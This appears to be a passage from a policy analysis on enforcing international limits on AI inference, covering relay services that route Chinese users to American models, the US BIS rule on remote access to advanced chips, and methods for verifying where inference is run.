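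In a second case from the same weeks, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about twenty vetted organisations on 26 June and to everyone else on 9 July. According to okhodjaev, who relies on press reports, federal officials had asked for a staggered release while agencies evaluated the models. The White House denied that it had given any approval or that companies needed it. The delay applied to American customers as well, so it did not amount to a limit on foreigners.

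It is also unclear whether US export-control law covers live use of a model over the internet. Okhodjaev calls this an open legal question. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, so the episode did not settle the question.

A provider's home state can evidently cut off foreign users within hours. To avoid cutting off everyone else, it has to choose a test that the provider can apply to each request. Providers can check, imperfectly, which country a connection comes from, but few know their users' citizenship. The order also worked because Anthropic is an American company. A party state whose residents used a non-party's model could only ask that country's government to cut them off.

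### How relays hide users

A relay gets around most region restrictions because the provider checks the relay's network address and the details of whoever opened the relay's accounts, instead of the user's.

Many customers who use a relay can look like a single customer to the model provider. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source programs that forward requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none tied each customer to a separate credential with the provider. According to MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, commercial relays also spread traffic over different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to pick out.

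Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a market that operates quite openly, where professors, students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Anthropic's models, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. American companies have added checks on location, phones, cards and, most recently, faces, and Qian finds that people began selling ways around each one. The White House warned in an April 2026 memo that Chinese entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for distillation. Qian objects that the memo mistakes a few laboratories for the whole market. The laboratories and the ordinary users may well use the same relays, and a provider would have difficulty telling them apart.

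### The Team Cymru measurement

The largest published count of relays comes from the security company Team Cymru. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on one or two companies would remove only a small part.

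Almost all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, so relays with other software may be missing from the count. The total is also a poor measure of use, because some of the servers may be idle or have few customers in China.

The researchers also had traffic data for one group of relays, which were on rented servers at a few hosting companies in the United States. More than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of these relays. Over eight days in late August, users at those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. If all the uploads had been plain text at four bytes per token, they would have totaled 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 440 billion a day. The true number is probably lower, because the connections also carried formatting and perhaps images. Nobody can scale this up to 80,000 relays without knowing how busy the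 others are.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The uploads were less than 1% of what users uploaded to the whole group. The published figures do not show where the rest went. It may have gone to other providers or through further relays.

The heavy uploads could come from large-scale automated querying. However, the researchers could not read the prompts or the answers, so they could not confirm distillation or any other abuse. Ordinary programming can also produce lopsided traffic, because a coding assistant often sends long files and the earlier conversation with every request. A 20,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer has an input-to-output ratio of 20 to 1.

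Team Cymru passed the relays' addresses to the affected providers, which can use them to look for the accounts behind the traffic. Governments could use similar data as evidence that inference had crossed a border. But these relays were vulnerable because they were in the provider's own country, where the authorities could order hosting companies to close them. Relays in a third country would be harder to close.

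### What relay customers receive

Buyers cannot be sure that a relay uses the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial relays that sell model access in restricted regions without disclosing where they send requests. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one of these relays. By searching for other software that used the same addresses, the researchers found 17 relays and 187 papers that relied on them. Most of those papers' authors worked in regions such as China. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

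The researchers tested three popular services in detail, each with eight models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's characteristic responses with those of known models. Three more cases differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. The fingerprint test gives only a probability, poor performance can have causes other than a substituted model, and the tests don't cover the other 14 services. Still, a drop of nearly 47 percentage points means that these customers weren't getting the service they had paid for.

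*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found problems with newer models too. The researchers tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers compared the relays' answers to knowledge questions with those from the official APIs. Seven of the cheaper relays differed from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the others. With so few relays, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven of these gained or lost a warning flag, so passing once is weak evidence that a relay will keep delivering the same model.

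Wu and colleagues also looked for tampering and found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. Four relays returned instructions to run software tools although the request forbade this, but none did so in the second round.

Token counts were less reliable. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could check account balances at six services, and at all six the charge matched the reported usage, so customers at one of them paid for the surplus tokens. That relay may have added hidden text to the requests or counted tokens differently.

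The two studies cover different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues sent every request from the United States, and most of their relays had to offer an English interface and accept a credit card or PayPal. That excludes many services that people in China would use.

Under a limit on the amount of inference, a party that asked its companies to report foreign inference from their invoices could get a figure far too high. Model names are also unreliable, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would be hard to apply to inference that came through a relay. Counts of relay traffic may also overstate how much people use frontier models, since some relays may be answering with cheaper ones.

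### China's restrictions on foreign AI services

China restricts its users' access to foreign AI services. Its national internet filter, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign websites. Regulations it published in July 2023 require AI services to comply with Chinese laws and administrative requirements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that relay sellers break both these rules and the American providers' terms.

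On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, posted a notice on the messaging service WeChat warning Chinese developers about relays to foreign models. According to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026), the ministry said that some relays operated "without proper qualification and with weak security controls". It also said that some stored users' data without adequate encryption, that sensitive information could leak or be sold, and that data might be transferred abroad without authorisation. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* adds that the ministry warned of relays that swap one model for another, the problem Zhang and colleagues had measured.

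The notice was a warning about data security. The ministry acknowledged that some relay operators were legitimate, and it advised developers to use authorised platforms. About a month earlier, Qian had judged that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using advanced American models. Many were still doing so through relays or, as RTÉ reports, VPNs.

China's experience shows that a government with strong control over its internet may tolerate foreign inference that benefits its own developers. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a determined state could block foreign AI. A party to an inference limit would also be tempted to tolerate foreign inference. If inference abroad did not count against its cap, every request its companies sent to a non-party would add to its capacity, and the government could gain by not monitoring those requests closely.

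### When the foreign provider accepts the user

TechRadar reports that American users already turn to Chinese models, mainly because the models are cheap. Some download the weights and others pay a company to run the model. If the United States joined an inference limit and China did not, Chinese providers would have no reason to refuse these customers, so the American government would have to act within its own borders. No state has yet tried this to enforce a cap on inference, and the likely results depend on how people reach and pay for foreign services.

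The most direct way to stop users from reaching the service would be to block its network addresses, but users could evade a block more easily than a provider's checks. A user in China needs a relay because the American provider refuses connections and payments from there. When the provider is willing, the user only has to get past the state's filter, and an ordinary VPN may be enough. The provider could help by changing addresses or by using a large cloud company's servers, where a block might also affect unrelated websites. Banning VPNs would interfere with a great deal of lawful activity, which many democracies would find hard to justify for the sake of a limit on computation.

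A government could also order banks and card companies to refuse payments to the provider. This would probably put off many casual subscribers, who have little reason to go to much trouble for a chatbot. It would not affect a free service that earns money from advertising or seeks market share. Determined customers could pay in other ways. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency is helping the market in relays to American models. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Such software may let investigators follow some of the payments, although that is slower than refusing a card.

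App stores offer similar control. Apple and Google can withdraw an app in one country, which would make a foreign chatbot less convenient for people who mainly use their phones, though they could still open its website. The heaviest users, companies that send thousands of automated requests, would hardly be affected because they use the API.

Business customers are easier to regulate. They sign contracts, keep invoices and have money to lose if a regulator fines them. A party could forbid them to buy inference from unlicensed foreign providers, or allow it if they report how much they buy. The second option would require a rule on which state's limit the inference counts against.

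Such a law would need to cover every company controlled by owners in the party, wherever it operates, something like Anthropic's ownership test in reverse. Otherwise, a bank in a party state could have its subsidiary in a non-party country call the model and email the results back. Inspectors would still have to find out what the subsidiary had bought.

The state may also have some leverage over the foreign provider. A company that wants large business customers often needs local staff to sell and support its service. The government can let the local subsidiary operate only if the parent company reports its users in the country or limits their use. The provider would then have a reason to check network addresses, payments and ownership, much as American companies do with users in China. A provider with no staff or assets in the country can ignore these conditions.

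Software makers and routing services inside the party can be even more useful, because one company may handle requests for many customers. Sun and colleagues cite a large, openly run routing service that reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month, or about 6.7 trillion a day. An outside estimate put its earlier volume near 2% of the world total. Even on the highest estimate, the daily input of the 304 relays in Team Cymru's group was about 7% of this one company's daily total. A regulator could require such companies to exclude unlicensed foreign providers and record which provider answered each request. It could also compare the token counts shown to customers with what the provider billed the intermediary.

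These measures suit a cap on total inference, because a party can tolerate some students using VPNs if it can account for its large companies. A ban on dangerous uses is harder to enforce. Large-scale automated AI research would need a lot of tokens and money, so controls on businesses and payments might detect it, but they would probably miss someone who wanted only a few answers about a biological weapon.

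Some users who lost access to foreign services would run open-weight models at home instead. A chip register like the one in MIRI's draft would cover their chips if they needed more than 16 H100s.

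## Renting chips in another country

A company that rents chips abroad has much more control than one that sends requests to a foreign provider. It chooses which model to run, and it can use the chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Under an inference limit, a company that had reached its cap at home could continue running inference in another country without any AI provider's consent.

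The United States has written detailed rules on such rentals. The rules were meant to keep advanced computing power from China, so they do not cap inference in general or restrict American companies' own use. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to decide how to count rented capacity, which customers to include and what a foreign data-centre operator must find out about them. Anyone drafting an inference limit would face the same problems.

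### What a renter controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides cloud services into three types, according to how much the customer manages:

| Type of service | What the customer does | Who chooses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Rents machines and installs its own software | The customer |
| Platform as a service | Trains or runs a model with the cloud company's tools | Usually the customer |
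| Software as a service | Uses a finished program, such as a hosted AI model | The provider |

API access to a model belongs in the last row. Remote access to compute means the first row and much of the second.

A cloud company knows which customer rented which chips and for how long, because it has to bill for them. It does not normally look at what the customer runs on them. Officials can therefore use rental records to find out how much capacity a company rents abroad, but not whether the company used it to answer questions or to train a model.

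Chinese companies have had a strong reason to rent chips abroad, since US law stops them from buying the best ones. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that these companies may have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60%, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. The estimate is uncertain, and IAPS uses it to argue for new legislation. But even a tenth of the reported access would equal 67,000 H100s, enough to hold about 4,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each.

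Much less is known about individual rental companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, has appeared in press reports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted buyers. This second-hand account does not establish who used Megaspeed's chips or whether the company broke any rule.

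### US policy before November 2026

For years BIS did not treat chip rentals as exports. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use a program on its US server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

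In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls. From 17 November, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS wanted to stop such companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement covers those subsidiaries.

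Chips sold to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary were clearly "for" a Chinese company. It was much less clear whether this was also true if a Malaysian company bought the chips, kept them and rented them to the same subsidiary. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rentals, and BIS left its older opinions in place.

BIS began asking about remote users in a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register. Licence applicants had to list remote users who were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or owned by companies from those places. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised ones. But these requirements applied to potential remote users of chips proposed for export to China, whereas most of the concern about rentals involves data centres elsewhere.

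In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rentals. The Senate also had to agree, so Li (2026) was premature in writing, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, that geography no longer limited US controls. WilmerHale reports that the bill had not become law by 18 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

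The two chambers' texts also differ in scope. The Senate version, S. 3519, covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS considers this too narrow, because a company could train a model on a cloud provider's managed platform instead of renting bare machines, and recommends adding platform services. The House version's broader definition appears to include software as a service. That could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models through an API, which goes well beyond renting chips.

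### Section 744.24 step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate. It is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since 19 November 2026, even though BIS is collecting comments until mid-January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it.

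The main provision on rentals is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 H100s to a data-centre operator in Osaka, which plans to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company. The server maker would need a licence from BIS, even though no party to the transaction is in the United States or China.

BIS has jurisdiction because of the hardware. Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips on the US control list, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Export rules often exempt foreign products if American parts account for only a small share of their value, but Morrison Foerster notes that sellers cannot use that exemption here if they know of a prohibited use. Building the chips into a Taiwanese machine therefore does not exempt a server maker that has this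 knowledge.

The seller must also have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, the restricted access. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is so (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If the server maker already strongly suspected it, it could not avoid the rule by waiting for written proof.

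#### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement begins when a data centre gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual ratings. The 800 H100s in the example come to about 12.7 million. BIS did not convert the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
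|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The Vanguard USA gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s. Rounding the chip's rating to 16,000 TPP gives exactly 750, so this is the same threshold with a rougher conversion. Because the limit is in TPP, a company can rent far fewer newer chips without triggering it, and that number will keep falling as chips improve.

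The threshold is lower than the one in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer receive, without a licence, 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. It is also much lower than the 10 megawatts at which BIS had advised exporters to look more closely at a data centre. That would power about 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and the rest of the server.

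A limit of 757 H100s is still high for inference, compared with the 16 in MIRI's draft agreement. A customer with 757 could run 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The customer could also reach the draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, at the chip speed assumed in the draft.

#### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. If the Osaka operator provided 400 of the H100s there and 400 in a linked centre in Seoul, the total would still be 800.

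But the rule counts capacity per data centre rather than per customer worldwide. The Hangzhou company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any of them exceeding the threshold. It might then run its own software across all ten sites. It is uncertain whether this would make the sites "linked", since the operators themselves would not be pooling anything.

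The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about whether to count several customers at the same data centre together. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies covered by the rule receive there, which suggests adding them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes access for a single restricted company. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rented 500 H100s from the Osaka operator, they would exceed the threshold under WilmerHale's description but not under Katten's.

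#### Ownership and customer checks

A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The Singapore subsidiary is therefore a Chinese customer, wherever its staff and servers are.

The server maker has to find this out from the Osaka operator. BIS expects the operator to run know-your-customer checks on everyone who rents from it, and expects the server maker to get enough information about those checks to show BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that control seems to matter as well as shareholding, so a company might need a closer look if its Chinese founder has sold most of his shares but still runs it. BIS included the ownership checks partly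 to stop companies from avoiding the controls through restructurings and spin-offs.

If the operator refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows about a prohibited use unless the maker can resolve the doubt before the sale. This gives the operator a commercial reason to cooperate, because it may not get any chips without satisfactory records.

Operators sometimes have to check their customers' customers too. An AI company in Seoul might rent the chips in Osaka and use them to train a model for the company in Hangzhou. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can still apply, even though the direct customer is Korean. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they would need for these checks.

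#### Later changes and existing services

Suppose instead that the Osaka operator bought the chips for Japanese customers and accepted the Singapore subsidiary as a customer a year later. The operator itself would then need a licence, even though the chips had not moved, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". The licence requirement also applies to anyone else holding the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. A seller that does not need a licence must tell the buyer about this obligation, according to National Law Review (2026).

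Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to continue doing so. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

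BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal it applies to sending most of the same chips directly to China. Section 744.24 therefore does not ban rentals outright. Its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how many operators decide that Chinese customers aren't worth the effort of serving.

#### The exception for recommender systems

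Online shops and social media companies use large numbers of chips to choose which products or posts to show people. BIS considers this less of a security threat, so sellers do not need a licence under section 744.24 if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", but they must file a report. Such a system may rank, filter or suggest existing content, but it may not generate text, images, audio, video or software.

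This is the rule's only exception based on what the chips do, and it would be hard to verify. It requires customers to use the capacity only for recommendations, but someone would have to confirm that they do. An H100 that ranks videos can also run a language model, and the cloud company may have no reason to check which it is doing. A treaty that exempted medical or educational inference would have the same problem.

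### Training, inference and hosted models

BIS says in its summary that the aim is to prevent companies from countries of concern from training advanced models, but it later refers to computing power for "training or running" such models. The licence requirement depends on how much capacity the customer can use, so it applies to both training and running models. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s solely to run a customer-service chatbot would exceed the threshold.

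It is less clear whether the rule applies to a Chinese company that rents no chips and only calls a model through an API. There are two plausible readings.

On the narrower reading, the rule applies only when the customer can decide what the chips do. An API customer cannot, because the provider chooses the model, runs the software and divides the chips among thousands of users. BIS's older opinions on hosted software support this reading, and Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. IAPS likewise treats control over access to models as a power that Congress would grant if it extended the Remote Access Security Act to software services.

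The broader reading relies on the words "to or for". When a model answers a company's questions, the chips running it are doing work for that company. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble, BIS's published explanation of the rule, on a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI, and D:5 is the group of arms-embargoed countries. An AI company that rented servers in Osaka and sold API access to the company in Hangzhou would fit those words. Katten and Jones Day describe the rule in similar terms, but neither explains whether "providing" a model means answering requests or handing over the weights.

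The preamble makes the broader reading hard to dismiss, but it does not explain how to apply a threshold measured in chips to customers who share them. Suppose 5,000 H100s serve one model and the Hangzhou company accounts for 10% of the work. The company would have access to 5,000 chips if BIS counted every chip that might process its requests, but only 500, which is below the threshold, if BIS counted the company's share of the work.

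Counting by share would affect only very large customers. For example, if a model needs 100 billion operations per token and runs on chips that reach 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s could read about 260 billion tokens a day. Writing answers uses the chips less efficiently, so the real volume would be lower, but still far more than most companies need.

The location of the chips matters on either reading. Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. National Law Review points out that the Hangzhou company could therefore rent any number of H100s in Virginia without breaching this rule. An American AI company could also route its Chinese-owned customers' requests to US servers.

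The gap is odd for a security measure, since the customer gets the same computing power either way. But the chips stay where US authorities can inspect them, cut them off or demand the operator's records. If the United States joined an inference limit, the parties would still need to decide whether work for foreign customers counted against the American allowance.

### Disputes over legal authority and past rentals

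BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but critics question whether the law allows it. Congress gave BIS its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service that non-Americans provide outside the United States. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law.

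The argument is strongest against the parts of the rule that apply after a sale. When a server maker exports chips, BIS can plainly attach conditions to their use, as it has long done for other goods. When the Osaka operator signs a new customer a year later, it is selling a service, and the chips stay where they are. BIS answers that the export regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's use or user. That definition gives BIS a textual basis, but a court might ask whether Congress meant to cover a customer who never possesses the chips.

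BIS also claimed that many past rentals had been unlawful. In the preamble, it interpreted the October 2023 phrase "for an entity" to cover chips sent to a third country when a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power. It said companies that had broken this requirement should report themselves.

This interpretation surprised many lawyers. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review objects that BIS is applying a prohibition retroactively. According to Wiley, US controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access under the older opinions. BIS can reply that those opinions concerned providing capacity as a service, while the 2023 rule concerned selling chips. This distinction is coherent, but BIS had ample opportunity to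 explain it while data centres were being built across Southeast Asia for Chinese customers, and companies could reasonably have drawn the opposite conclusion from its silence.

The older rule, as BIS now reads it, also works differently from section 744.24:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | October 2023 rule, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | Licence needed | Below the threshold |
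| 10,000 | 4,000 | Below 50% | Licence needed |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The table assumes the seller knew about the rental when it shipped the chips. The first row matters for small operators, who might otherwise think they only need to stay below 758 H100s.

Law firms advising industry have focused on the burden of the checks and the low threshold. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, cloud companies and foundries. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt from section 744.24. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but may need one to rent them to a Chinese customer.

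### What a treaty could copy

Much of the counting method would suit an inference limit. Parties could add up rented capacity in TPP, combine linked sites and trace a customer to its ultimate parent. They could also adopt the presumption against a data centre that refuses to answer, so they would not have to prove what happened inside a building that inspectors cannot enter.

The BIS ownership test checks whether a customer belongs to a rival country, but a party to an inference limit would mainly need to know what its own companies rent abroad. Finding this out is easier in one respect, because a government can order domestic companies to report every foreign contract. Officials could compare those reports with data-centre operators' records. Host countries may also collect useful information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to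 disclose their chip imports and power use, though such records would not name the customers who rent the chips.

A treaty would also need a lower threshold and, if it capped the amount of inference, a measure of time. Section 744.24 counts the capacity a customer can use. A company that rented 7,000 H100s for a week would exceed its threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year would not, even though the second would have about five times as many chip-hours. Chip-hours are easy to find in cloud bills, but they combine training with inference and include time when the chips are idle.

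Enforcement powers are much harder to copy. The United States can regulate an operator in Osaka because the chips remain subject to US law after they are sold and the operator will want more of them. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export-control system, while the people and companies involved could face blacklisting or temporary export bans. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS is treating remote access as a form of diversion, comparable to shipping the chips to China.

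These threats are credible because most advanced AI chips depend on American designs or technology. It is too early to know whether BIS would carry them out against a friendly government, or whether they would change that government's behaviour. They would be less effective against an operator that already had enough chips or could buy good ones made without American technology.

If the United States joined an inference limit, it could use this leverage to support the agreement, for example by making chip sales conditional on reports of rentals to customers in party states. Without the United States, most parties would have no comparable power over a foreign data centre. Portugal could order a company in Lisbon to declare the chips it rents in a non-party state and fine it for lying, but it could not withhold chips from an operator there that refused to confirm the numbers.

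## Detecting inference that crosses a border

Portugal could fine the company in Lisbon only if it learned that the company had lied about the chips it rents abroad. The evidence might be in several countries. In the earlier example of a translator whose request passes through Dublin and San Francisco to chips in Johor, each government could see a different part of the transaction. An agreement would add international inspectors, who could compare what the parties report.

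| Observer | What it can find out | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| State where the chips are | How many chips there are, who operates them and how hard they work | Who sent each request |
| State where the user is | Which foreign servers its residents connect to and what its companies pay | What the foreign chips computed |
| Provider's home state | The provider's accounts, including its customers and its sites abroad | Users behind a relay, or what a foreign licensee does |
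| International inspectorate | Declarations from all parties | Anything that only a non-party knows |
| Party looking at a non-party from outside | Chip sales, large buildings and some power use | What the chips run, and for whom |

Researchers have mostly studied how to verify limits on training, so their methods reveal more about what chips are doing than about whom they serve.

### Chips inside a party

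Inspectors can check a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft by counting the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors check chips' unique identifiers, monitor the exits of data centres and install their own cameras inside to catch anyone who removes, adds or alters chips. Officials can use a reliable register to work out the most inference a country's chips could perform, but not how much they did perform or for which country's users.

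For the next step, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which operators declare what their chips did. Inspectors then check that the declared jobs took place and followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large group of undeclared chips. If all of this is true, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the agreement. The method covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months. The study is a working paper from the research institute RAND and has not been peer reviewed.

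Inspectors can try to classify chips' workloads from outside measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, from signs such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips were. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fool such measurements, for example by running training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. They suggest that an inspector review the code once while the chips run an approved job, record the pattern of power use, and compare later readings with it.

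Even a perfect classifier based on power use would not show whether inference crosses a border, because inference for a customer in Lisbon uses the same power as inference for a customer in Kuala Lumpur.

Inspectors can learn more by re-running a sample of declared inference. The operator keeps a log of prompts, answers and model versions. Inspectors pick entries at random and repeat them on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have secured. If the same model and prompt produce the declared answer, the entry is probably genuine. If 1% of entries are false and every false entry fails the test, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

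An honest entry might also fail, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can change a word in the answer. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. The trusted cluster also has to handle model weights and private prompts, so designers want it to release little more than a pass or fail result.

A pass confirms which model ran and what prompt it received, but not who sent the prompt. A prompt in Portuguese might hint at where the request came from, but a system that releases only a pass or fail would hide the prompt. The best evidence of a request's origin is in the provider's customer records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring through cloud companies' billing records as possible today, although each company's records cover only its own customers.

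Inspectors could require providers to log the country each request comes from, and compare a sample of the logs with the providers' invoices. The translator's request would be logged as Irish, because the software maker in Dublin sent it under its own account. Inspectors could then examine the software maker's records if Ireland were a party, but they probably couldn't trace the request any further if the intermediary were in a non-party.

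### Malaysia's planned disclosure rule

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose information including how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. No such law is in force yet. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the law as under consideration, and The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari has since said that the duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, so data centres might not have to disclose chips made without American technology.

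The minister wants to know whether chips imported for use in Malaysia are leaving the country, which is a separate question from who uses them. A chip that stayed in Johor and processed queries from Shanghai all day would apparently raise no concern under this test.

Power figures would not give a reliable chip count either. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its full rating. Officials would also have to know how much electricity goes to cooling, memory and other equipment. Even if they established that the chips alone drew 10 megawatts at full rating, that could mean about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 1.6 times the computing power in TPP. The minister did not specify whether operators would have to report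 chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

Malaysia knows even less about the users. Its current rules do not require data centres to identify their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The trade ministry told a newspaper in November that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. It expects to collect customer information under the new requirements. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would have to identify their "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud companies.

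Even with those names, officials may not be able to identify the users. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post notes that many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that some provide only the building and power, so they may not know who uses the chips. The tenant might rent its chips to an AI company, which might serve thousands of customers through an API. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) counts 55 operating data centres in Malaysia, so officials could visit all of them, but following each chain of contracts would take much longer.

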